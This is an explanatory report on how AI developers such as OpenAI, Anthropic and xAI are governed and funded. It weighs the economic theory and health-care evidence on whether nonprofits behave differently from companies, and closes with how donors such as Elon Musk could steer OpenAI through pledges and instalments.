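# Nonprofit and for-profit governance of AI developers: donors, boards, investors and accountability

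## What legal forms do AI developers take, and who controls each?

AI developers are the organisations that build and train large AI models, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Most are ordinary companies and a few are charities. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make those two chatbots, are companies with unusual governance. A charity appoints every director of OpenAI's business, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. An organisation's legal form determines who owns it, what goals its leaders must pursue, where its surplus goes and who can replace the people in charge. These questions matter more for AI developers than in most industries because the developers themselves warn of disaster from their products. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, for example, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class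 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### Boards, duties and votes

A board of directors heads a corporation, whether for-profit or nonprofit. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff and runs the organisation from day to day. It also approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. Anthropic begins the explanation of its own governance with this division of labour.

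Directors of charities and companies owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organisation. Loyalty means that a director may not use the post for private gain at the organisation's expense. Care means reading the papers, asking questions and taking advice before voting. A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, while a company's directors owe it largely to its investors.

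In a company, shareholders elect the directors. A share normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can give some shares more votes than others. Suppose it issues 100 Class A shares with one vote each and 20 Class B shares with ten votes each. The Class B holders own a sixth of the company but cast two-thirds of the votes (200 of 300). Founders often use this "dual-class" structure to raise outside money while keeping control. Lichtenberg, using data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

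Investors in younger companies usually negotiate for more than a vote. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the standard terms for a start-up with venture capital, which is money from funds that specialise in young firms. The investors get board seats, through which they can hire and dismiss senior managers, and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. If the start-up disappoints and needs rescuing, the next investors may appoint their own board.

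### Nonprofits, ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. It can still charge customers, pay good salaries and even own a company, but it must keep any surplus for its purpose. The nonprofits that matter in AI are mostly US charities, which receive tax exemption in return for keeping to a stated mission. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors commonly choose their own successors, forming what is called a self-perpetuating board. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets and purpose.

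An ordinary company may pursue any lawful business. Its shareholders own it, its directors must serve the company and those shareholders, and the board may pay out profits as dividends.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company and may pay dividends to its shareholders, but its directors have a different duty. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. The statute, which Frazier (2025) quotes in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, does not specify how much weight each should get.

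If a developer's own testers think a finished model is dangerous, and holding it back for six months would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors' duties depend on the developer's legal form. A charity's directors must ask which course serves its purpose, and the lost $1 billion matters only as money it could have spent on that purpose. Directors of an ordinary company have to defend the delay as good for the company in the long run. Courts usually give them a good deal of room to do so, since lawsuits and a ruined reputation also cost money. Directors of a PBC may count the danger to outsiders for its own sake, but they may also lawfully decide that the $1 billion matters more.

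### Who controls six developers

The table gives the arrangements of late 2026, with a date where a figure is older.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who supplies the money | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a charity (OpenAI Foundation) | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Microsoft and other investors | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace |
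| Anthropic | PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' special share decides the other three | Public shareholders, Google, Amazon and other business partners | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders; two founders held just over half the votes in 2025 | Alphabet, from its profits and its investors | Alphabet's management, for DeepMind's own chief |
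| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes in 2025 | Meta's advertising business and its investors | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes can replace |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Part of an ordinary company (a Texas corporation) | Shareholders; Elon Musk's votes decide | SpaceX, from its investors and other businesses | Holders of Class B shares, which Musk controls |
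| Allen Institute for AI | Charity | No shareholder vote; its bylaws govern appointments | The late Paul Allen and Allen's estate; research grants | The board |

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has special voting rights that let it appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company, and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its shares alone would not give it this power. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion since 2019, as The Decoder reported. Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep OpenAI's charitable purpose in charge, says that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that others can also dismiss them. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined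 the boards in July 2026, and a stock-market listing is possible in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Anthropic spreads the same powers among more people. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's share gives any claim on profits (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Amazon and Google hold stock with a full claim on profits but almost no votes.

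The board decides whether to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trust's majority of seats does not guarantee it a majority of sitting directors. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had gone through the company's charter. The trust's choices then filled three of the six occupied seats, and the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed, and unlike most companies does not need an independent nominating committee. It has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

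Musk controls SpaceX more tightly than anyone controls either company. xAI, which makes the Grok models, began as a Nevada benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Musk held 85% of SpaceX's votes when the company published its prospectus that May, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each Class B share ten votes and lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) pointed out in a letter of protest that Class B holders would keep that right as long as a single Class B share existed.

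In most dual-class companies, the board can formally dismiss the founder, even if the founder could then replace the board. SpaceX's filing appears to remove that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, and that he controls those votes.

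Google DeepMind and Meta are simpler cases. DeepMind is a division of Google, so its chief, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management, with no trust or charity between them. Google and Meta have long paid for AI mostly with advertising revenue, but the costs have grown so large that both are also looking to investors. Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and by October Meta was considering a $95 billion share sale, KSL reported.

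The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle charity that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, works on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by the institute to build open AI models for science. Anthropic expected to keep more than 700 times as much, about $117 billion, from its listing and an accompanying private sale of shares. The figure comes from the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter written with a bot's help. Charities can develop AI models, but none has yet found donors who will pay for the largest ones.

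### OpenAI's three forms since 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the most advanced models, and they created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money while the charity stayed in control. Frazier quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and release it from the charity's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the charity in control. The change took effect on October 28, 2025, when the charity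 became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to the two attorneys general in the terms.

The profit cap limited each investor's total return to a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first investors and expected to set lower ones later. An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion went to the charity. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought might happen if it built AGI. The Future of Life Institute complained that the size of the cap was not transparent, so outsiders could not work out how much the charity stood to receive.

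The 2025 change abolished the caps. In the same example, the investor now keeps the whole $3 billion, and the charity relies on its own shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued those shares at about $130 billion. The charity also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In effect, the charity exchanged a claim on nearly all the value above the caps for a quarter of the company's entire value. That is the better deal for the charity if OpenAI does merely very well. If AGI turns out to be worth what the founders imagined in 2019, the charity has probably given up a great deal, even with the warrant.

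### Funders, board decisions and accountability

Pressure from funders may outweigh formal powers such as those in the table. A supplier of money, computing power, talent or know-how can have informal control, meaning influence that does not come from votes or board seats. For example, according to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it and has owned about $1 billion of its stock since November 2026. A charity has no investors, but a donor who covers most of its budget can be just as hard to refuse. Comparing legal forms therefore requires examining what each funder's money buys and whether the developer could manage without it.

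Boards can also make bad decisions without outside pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above investors' returns. Independence from investors does not give these people good judgement or good information about what staff are building. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees.

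If a charity's board neglects the mission and nobody inside objects, the attorney general can go to court. In a company, shareholders can vote, if their votes can affect the outcome, or bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf that is usually against its own directors. A member of the public whom an unsafe model might harm generally lacks standing, the right to bring such a claim. Outsiders also need to know what a board has done before they can challenge it. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies do not have to make much public. Anthropic, as a listed company, must now report regularly to its shareholders and the securities regulator. OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so it does not yet face the same rules.

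## Do nonprofits behave differently from companies doing the same work?

The main reason to expect a difference is the nondistribution constraint, which bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to the people who control it. The law professor Henry Hansmann set out the standard argument in 1980. A family that pays a nursing home to look after a father with dementia cannot see how often the staff turn him in bed at night, and he may be unable to tell them. If the home is a company, its owners can cut the night shift and keep the savings. The people who control a nonprofit home may not keep them, so the family has some reason to trust it. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, because an ordinary contract does little to protect buyers who cannot judge what they have bought.

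Donors have even less information than families about what their money buys. Someone who gives $100 for famine relief on another continent never sees the food arrive. Hansmann (1981), answering a critic, stressed that contract failure is much weaker where nonprofits sell services than where they depend on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and limits the idea to donors, on the ground that nonprofits built around customers solve a different problem. Hospitals and nursing homes are therefore a demanding test of the theory, since they mostly charge for their services.

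### The Glaeser and Shleifer model

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the argument into a simple model. A manager first decides whether to set up a company or a nonprofit. Buyers then pay a price that depends on the quality they expect. The manager then chooses the quality, q, they actually get. Buyers cannot sue if q is lower than they expected, because no court can verify it.

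Producing quality q costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. The manager also personally loses b for every unit by which q falls short of an ideal level, perhaps through a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation. This loss is the same whether the organization is a nonprofit or a company.

In the company, the manager is also the owner and keeps every dollar saved. The owner raises quality until c'(q) = b, where c'(q) is the cost of the next unit of quality and b is the guilt that unit relieves.

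A nonprofit's manager cannot take the surplus home but can spend it on perquisites, such as a better office, shorter hours or longer holidays. A dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars of cash to the manager, where d is less than 1, because someone with the cash could buy the perquisites but would usually prefer something else. Saving a dollar on quality therefore gains the manager only d dollars, so the condition becomes d × c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Since b/d is larger than b, the manager provides more quality.

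Suppose that c(q) = q²/2, so the next unit of quality costs q, and let b = 1 and d = 0.5. Quality is then 1 in the company and 2 in the nonprofit. The two managers are equally kind, since both have the same b, but the nonprofit's manager gains only half as much from shirking.

A selfish person might still found the nonprofit, because buyers foresee this and will pay it more. Suppose they would pay $10 for a quality of 2, and m dollars less for each unit by which they expect quality to fall short. The table shows what the manager gets in each case after subtracting the cost of providing the quality and any guilt, with the nonprofit's surplus counted at half its value.

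| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of providing it | $0.50 | $2 |
| Price if buyers care a little (m = 2) | $8 | $10 |
| Manager's gain if m = 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Price if buyers care a lot (m = 6) | $4 | $10 |
| Manager's gain if m = 6 | 2.5 | 4 |

With these numbers, the nonprofit is the better choice once m passes 4.5. If buyers would pay $20 for full quality instead of $10, m would have to pass 9.5, because the manager would give up much more cash. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable organisation is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

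Donations change a nonprofit's behaviour more than a company's. They can fund perquisites for a nonprofit's manager, who values each extra dollar of perquisites less than the last and so has even less reason to shirk, whereas a donation to a company only makes its owner richer. None of this depends on tax relief. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that people founded nonprofits such as the Sierra Club, a US conservation group, long before there was an income tax.

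### What breaks the result

The result depends on how much of each saved dollar reaches the people who choose the quality. Staff equity is the biggest threat to it. If a nonprofit owns a company whose managers hold shares in that company, the managers gain from every dollar the company saves, whatever the nonprofit's charter forbids. The more shares they hold, the closer d comes to 1. In the example, quality falls from 2 to about 1.1 at d = 0.9, and at d = 1 it equals the ordinary company's quality.

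The result also fails when managers do not care about quality. If b is zero, so is b/d, and both organisations in the example provide only the quality that a contract can enforce. The nondistribution constraint only weakens a manager's reason to behave badly, so good behaviour still requires some other motive. At the other extreme, a manager whom everyone knows to be devoted to quality may not need the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a for-profit firm and still reassured everyone.

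A nonprofit's promise of quality also isn't credible if its founder can charge high prices and then turn it into a company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made the promise fairly credible because it restricts what a converted organisation can do with past profits, though they acknowledged some abuses.

Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argued that oversight of nonprofits is so weak that they often come to resemble workers' cooperatives. He found signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church, though all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, mainly, he thought, because of competition. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the theory's central comparison, between what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.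 The model can account for part of this criticism. If weak oversight means that a nonprofit's manager also suffers less for poor work, b falls along with d, and when both are 0.5, quality returns to 1.

Buyers may have other protection. Luxury carmakers can rely on a reputation for quality to reassure buyers, and a patient who doubts a doctor can get a second opinion. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why the US has many nonprofit hospitals but not nonprofit doctors.

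### Deaths in hospitals and dialysis centres

The theory can only be tested in industries where nonprofits and companies do the same work, and there are few of these. Nonprofits run most museums and universities but hardly any industrial firms (*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders*, 2025). Most of the evidence therefore comes from health care.

Selection bias is the main difficulty, because patients are not assigned to hospitals at random. If sicker people tend to go to one kind of hospital, its death rate will be higher even if its care is just as good. Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, such as age and diagnosis.

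*Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares nonprofit and for-profit dialysis centres in the US, which clean the blood of people with failed kidneys. Among 400,040 patients, those at nonprofit centres had 5% fewer hospital admissions. Adjusting for age, race, sex and time on dialysis reduced the gap to 4%, and adding region and how long the centre had had the same owner reduced it to 2%. The gap disappeared after a further adjustment for care from a kidney specialist before dialysis began. That information was available for only about 277,000 patients, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop, but the first figure alone would still overstate the nonprofits' effect on admissions.

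*A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (Ferguson, 2002), written for a Canadian Senate committee, examines the best-known estimate of hospital deaths. That meta-analysis pooled the results of 15 US studies of patients admitted between 1982 and 1995. The studies add up to about 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients, although many hospitals must appear in several of them. Devereaux et al. blacked out each paper's results before deciding whether to include it, so that the findings could not influence their choice.

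Adult patients had a 2.0% higher risk of death at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. Of the 14 adult results, six significantly favoured nonprofits and one for-profits. A separate study of 1.6 million patients found a larger gap of 9.5% in deaths around birth.

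Selection bias could easily create a gap of 2% or hide a bigger one, and there is some evidence that it hid one here. Where researchers reported results both with and without adjusting for how ill patients were, nonprofits looked better after the adjustment. That suggests nonprofits had sicker patients, in which case any illness missing from the records would make nonprofits look worse than they were. Teaching hospitals are more often nonprofit and might have improved the group's results, but three analyses that excluded them still found between 1% and 5% more deaths at for-profits.

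Differences in skilled staffing may explain part of the gap. In one study in the meta-analysis, the gap shrank from 6% to 4% after a further adjustment for skilled staff, and in another from 3% to 1%. This fits contract failure well, because patients notice the lobby and the food, but few can tell whether a ward has enough trained nurses.

Staffing still differs between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in newer US data. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profits called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, and 53% were burnt out, compared with 44%. The for-profits had much higher operating margins, so lack of money does not explain the shortage. However, the staffing and burnout figures are self-reported, and for-profits do not always have higher death rates. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization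 Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26% against 6.53%), but more of the for-profits' patients had to return to hospital within 30 days.

Results for dialysis conflict. Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, gathered the existing systematic reviews. One found an 8% higher risk of death at for-profit centres, and another found 19% higher payments for care at for-profit providers. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates for patients who started treatment between 1998 and 2003, but fewer patients on the transplant waiting list at for-profit centres. A dialysis centre loses a customer when a transplant succeeds, so the profit motive could explain this difference, but so could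 healthier patients at nonprofits.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes come closer to the theory's conditions, because many residents cannot judge their care, complain about it or easily move. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies, most of them American, with data from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofits, and in three, every one favoured for-profits. The rest had mixed results or no clear difference.

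They then pooled the four most common measures of quality:

| Measure | Nonprofit relative to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Odds of pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Odds of physical restraint | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four results favour nonprofits, but the last two confidence intervals include 1, so chance could account for those differences. Nonprofit homes provided 0.42 more hours of staffing per resident per day, or about 25 minutes. Pressure ulcers, which develop when people aren't moved, were 0.59 percentage points less common in nonprofit homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* estimated that the US would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every nursing home.

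Results vary a lot between the studies behind these averages, and Comondore and colleagues could not explain the variation by year, country or method. Some studies contradict the averages. In Ontario, *Factors associated with pressure ulcer and dehydration in long-term care settings* found both conditions more common in municipal and nonprofit homes than in for-profit ones. Findings on deaths are also hard to interpret. An Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, found that the risk of death in for-profit homes was 13% higher in cities and 17% higher in inner regional areas, but it found no difference in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays.

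A few older American studies found fewer deaths in for-profit homes. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes one from Illinois, where the for-profit advantage was 3%. The Illinois researchers counted only deaths inside the home, and they warned that for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital, which could lower a home's recorded deaths without preventing any.

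*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the most careful study of profit incentives in nursing homes, compares for-profit homes bought by private-equity firms with other for-profit homes, and does not include nonprofits. Private-equity firms buy companies to raise their value and usually sell them within a few years. Between 2000 and 2017, they bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the US. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

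In a simple before-and-after comparison, the death rate rose 0.3 percentage points more at homes bought by private equity than at homes that kept their owners, an increase of about 2% of the average rate. Gupta and colleagues also found that homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, they compared patients by how close they lived to a private-equity home. Patients strongly prefer a home nearby, and this distance appears unrelated to how ill they are, so the method comes closer to assigning patients to homes at random. By this method, going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death during the stay or the following 90 days by 11%.

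The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, by 3% per patient, but added registered nurses. Their sickest patients seem to have fared no worse. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. Gupta and colleagues caution that private-equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes in general. They also describe two earlier studies, one in Ohio that found little sign of falling quality and another that found buyouts increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not.

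Both groups of homes in this study have the same legal form, but the owners in one group have a stronger incentive to make a profit. Glaeser and Shleifer's model sets d = 1 for all companies. In practice, an owner with heavy debts and a plan to sell soon may behave differently from a family that has run one home for decades, and that difference can matter as much as the difference between a company and a nonprofit.

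### Hospitals that changed form

Another way to reduce selection bias is to follow the same hospital as its ownership changes, since its location and much of its patient population stay the same. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) did this for US hospitals from 1984 to 1995. Its patient data covered 133 hospitals that changed from government or nonprofit ownership to for-profit, and 81 that changed in the other direction.

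Hospitals often convert when they are in financial trouble, and care might already be getting worse. To account for this, Picone and colleagues tracked deaths for several years before and after each conversion. In the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, deaths among its elderly patients rose, its profits rose sharply and its staffing fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline, so the disruption of changing owners probably doesn't fully explain it.

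Picone and colleagues suggest that a hospital trying to save money would avoid cuts that cause deaths on the ward, because outsiders can easily trace those. It would instead do less testing or put less effort into discharge planning. The newer heart-attack figures fit that account, with fewer deaths during the stay and more readmissions. However, the sample was small. The hospitals that became for-profit contributed only 2,592 admissions, including those from before the change.

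A later and larger study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014, found no harm from conversion at 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010. It compared the two years before conversion with the two years after, leaving out the year of the change, and used 631 other hospitals as controls, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. The study's conclusion, as given in The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, was that margins improved but quality, death rates and the share of poor or minority patients did not change. Jha said in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) that legal form is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

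The 2014 study deserves more weight because it covers more conversions and more recent ones, but it does not fully settle the question. A nonprofit about to be sold may already be cutting costs like a company, so the formal change would alter little. The hospitals also chose to convert, which again introduces selection bias. Still, if the nonprofit form strongly protected patients, some effect would probably have shown up across 237 hospitals.

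Overall, the health-care evidence favours nonprofits by a small and uneven margin. The gap is most consistent in staffing, where cuts save a lot of money and patients cannot easily judge what they are losing. It is much less consistent in death rates.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Patients receive the service, and they or their families usually have some say in who provides it, but many of the people an AI developer could hurt have no dealings with it. If a model helps a criminal break into a water company's computers, the households that lose their water never agreed to any terms, and the paying customer may be satisfied with the product. This differs from contract failure, in which buyers get less than they paid for.

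The Glaeser and Shleifer model can still cover the care a developer takes to protect outsiders. Let q stand for that care, and suppose that buyers will not pay for any of it, so m = 0. The conditions for quality do not contain m, so the nonprofit still provides q = 2 and the company q = 1. But the manager now gains more from running a company (8.5) than from running a nonprofit (4). So buyers' distrust, which gives people a reason to found nonprofit nursing homes, gives them no reason to found nonprofit AI developers.

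In this version of the model, even a founder who cared deeply about outsiders would choose a company, because an owner can be as careful as they want. Any reason to choose a nonprofit must come from outside the model. A founder may want to bind successors and investors who care less, or to attract donors and idealistic staff. Both reasons rely on a promise about the future, which is only as reliable as the barriers to changing the legal form later. OpenAI's charity kept control through the 2025 restructuring, but the restructuring removed the profit caps.

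The size of b is also harder to guess. A nurse sees the patient who goes without care, whereas an AI developer's staff may never learn whom a rushed release has hurt. But some founders of AI developers say they fear catastrophe, and if they mean it, their b could be very large. The closest evidence from health care concerns nursing home residents who have nobody to speak up for them. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, cites earlier research in which for-profit homes tended to give worse care to people with dementia or no living relatives. If the difference between nonprofits and companies grows as victims become less able to complain, it could be larger in AI than in hospitals, though this extrapolates from people in a provider's care to people who have never heard of the developer.

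The value of d is easier to judge, and it suggests that putting a charity at the top of a company will not do much. Unlike managers at a nonprofit hospital, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold shares in their employers, so they gain when the business saves money or releases a product sooner. OpenAI's old profit cap would have made little difference to this, because investors who had not reached the cap kept their full share of each extra dollar. The theory applies far better to people such as Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, but they do not make the day-to-day decisions about how much testing a model gets.

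## How far can donors steer a nonprofit?

Donors don't own the charity they give to and usually don't elect its board. Their influence comes from the donations they might still make, so it depends on how badly the charity needs that money and who else might provide it.

### Resource dependence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the standard theory of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organisation tends to comply with outsiders who control something it needs. The pressure is strongest when the organisation cannot do without the resource, the supplier is free to withhold it and nobody else offers it. For example, a charity depends heavily on its electricity company, but the company cannot cut off the power just because it dislikes the new director, whereas a donor can stop giving for any reason.

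A common way to measure donor concentration is to square each donor's share of revenue and add up the squares. If one donor gives 80% and twenty others give 1% each, the score is 0.8² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.642. With a hundred equal donors, the score is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

| Donors | Score | Equivalent number of equal donors |
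|---|---|---|
| One donor | 1 | 1 |
| One giving 80%, twenty giving 1% each | 0.642 | 1.6 |
| One giving 70%, the rest unknown | 0.49 to 0.58 | 1.7 to 2 |
| A hundred equal donors | 0.01 | 100 |

The third row is roughly OpenAI's position in late 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces co-founder Greg Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, in which Elon Musk complains that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash contributions. The score is 0.49 if the other 30% came from many very small donors and 0.58 if it came from one person.

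The measure treats donors as if they decided independently, but twenty donors who belong to one church, or who all made their money in cryptocurrency, may stop giving in the same week. The measure also ignores whether the nonprofit can replace a donor, which matters just as much in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory.

Most research applies the formula to kinds of revenue, such as donations, fees and government grants, to test whether a mixture keeps a nonprofit financially healthy. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled 40 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that diversified nonprofits were only slightly healthier. Nonprofit Quarterly argues for diversifying because a charity funded entirely by government contracts may fail when one ends, while a charity that gets half its money from private grants can probably carry on.

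The effect does not hold everywhere. Using tax data on 11,335 US nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversifying revenue harmed their finances. This may be partly because each new source of money needs its own staff and paperwork. Portfolio theory, borrowed from investing, predicts that diversification makes income steadier but lower on average. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* concludes that nonprofits should not assume even that trade-off will hold.

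These studies provide little evidence about donors' power. If the only categories of income are donations, fees and grants, a charity funded by one billionaire gets the same score as a charity with ten thousand small donors. A charity can also be in excellent financial health because it does whatever its one rich donor wants.

### Pledges, instalments and restricted gifts

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Sam Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, Musk urged the larger figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.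 That comes to roughly $135 million, or 13 to 14 percent of the amount announced.

An unpaid pledge gives a donor influence. Researchers leave other jobs because the new organisation looks secure, and other donors may decide that it doesn't need their money. The charity then has commitments to meet, while the donor can still decide whether to pay. US courts will sometimes enforce a pledge, particularly if the charity spent money relying on it, but few charities want a reputation for suing their donors.

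Musk had offered to guarantee $1 billion for OpenAI. When his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, its lawyer asked him whether he had given anywhere near that much. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk answered, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had also given his ideas and reputation. In 2023, he had put the figure at $100 million. *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (Varona, 2025) reported that a March 2025 court ruling put his donations at over $44 million.

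Musk paid OpenAI $5 million a quarter for about a year and covered the rent on its San Francisco office until 2020, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. Quarterly instalments let a donor reconsider every three months with only one payment at risk. They are riskier for the charity, because it hires people for years. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and planned to have 120 by January 2019, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

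A donor who makes a restricted gift names a purpose, and the charity must spend the money on it. This often changes the charity's overall spending less than it appears to. Suppose an AI charity already spends $6 million of its general funds on safety research, and a donor gives it $5 million for safety research only. The charity can spend the gift as agreed, move $5 million of its own money to building larger models, and still spend $6 million on safety. The restriction raises total safety spending only if the gift is larger than what the charity would have spent on safety anyway, or if the donor also makes the charity promise to keep up its own spending.

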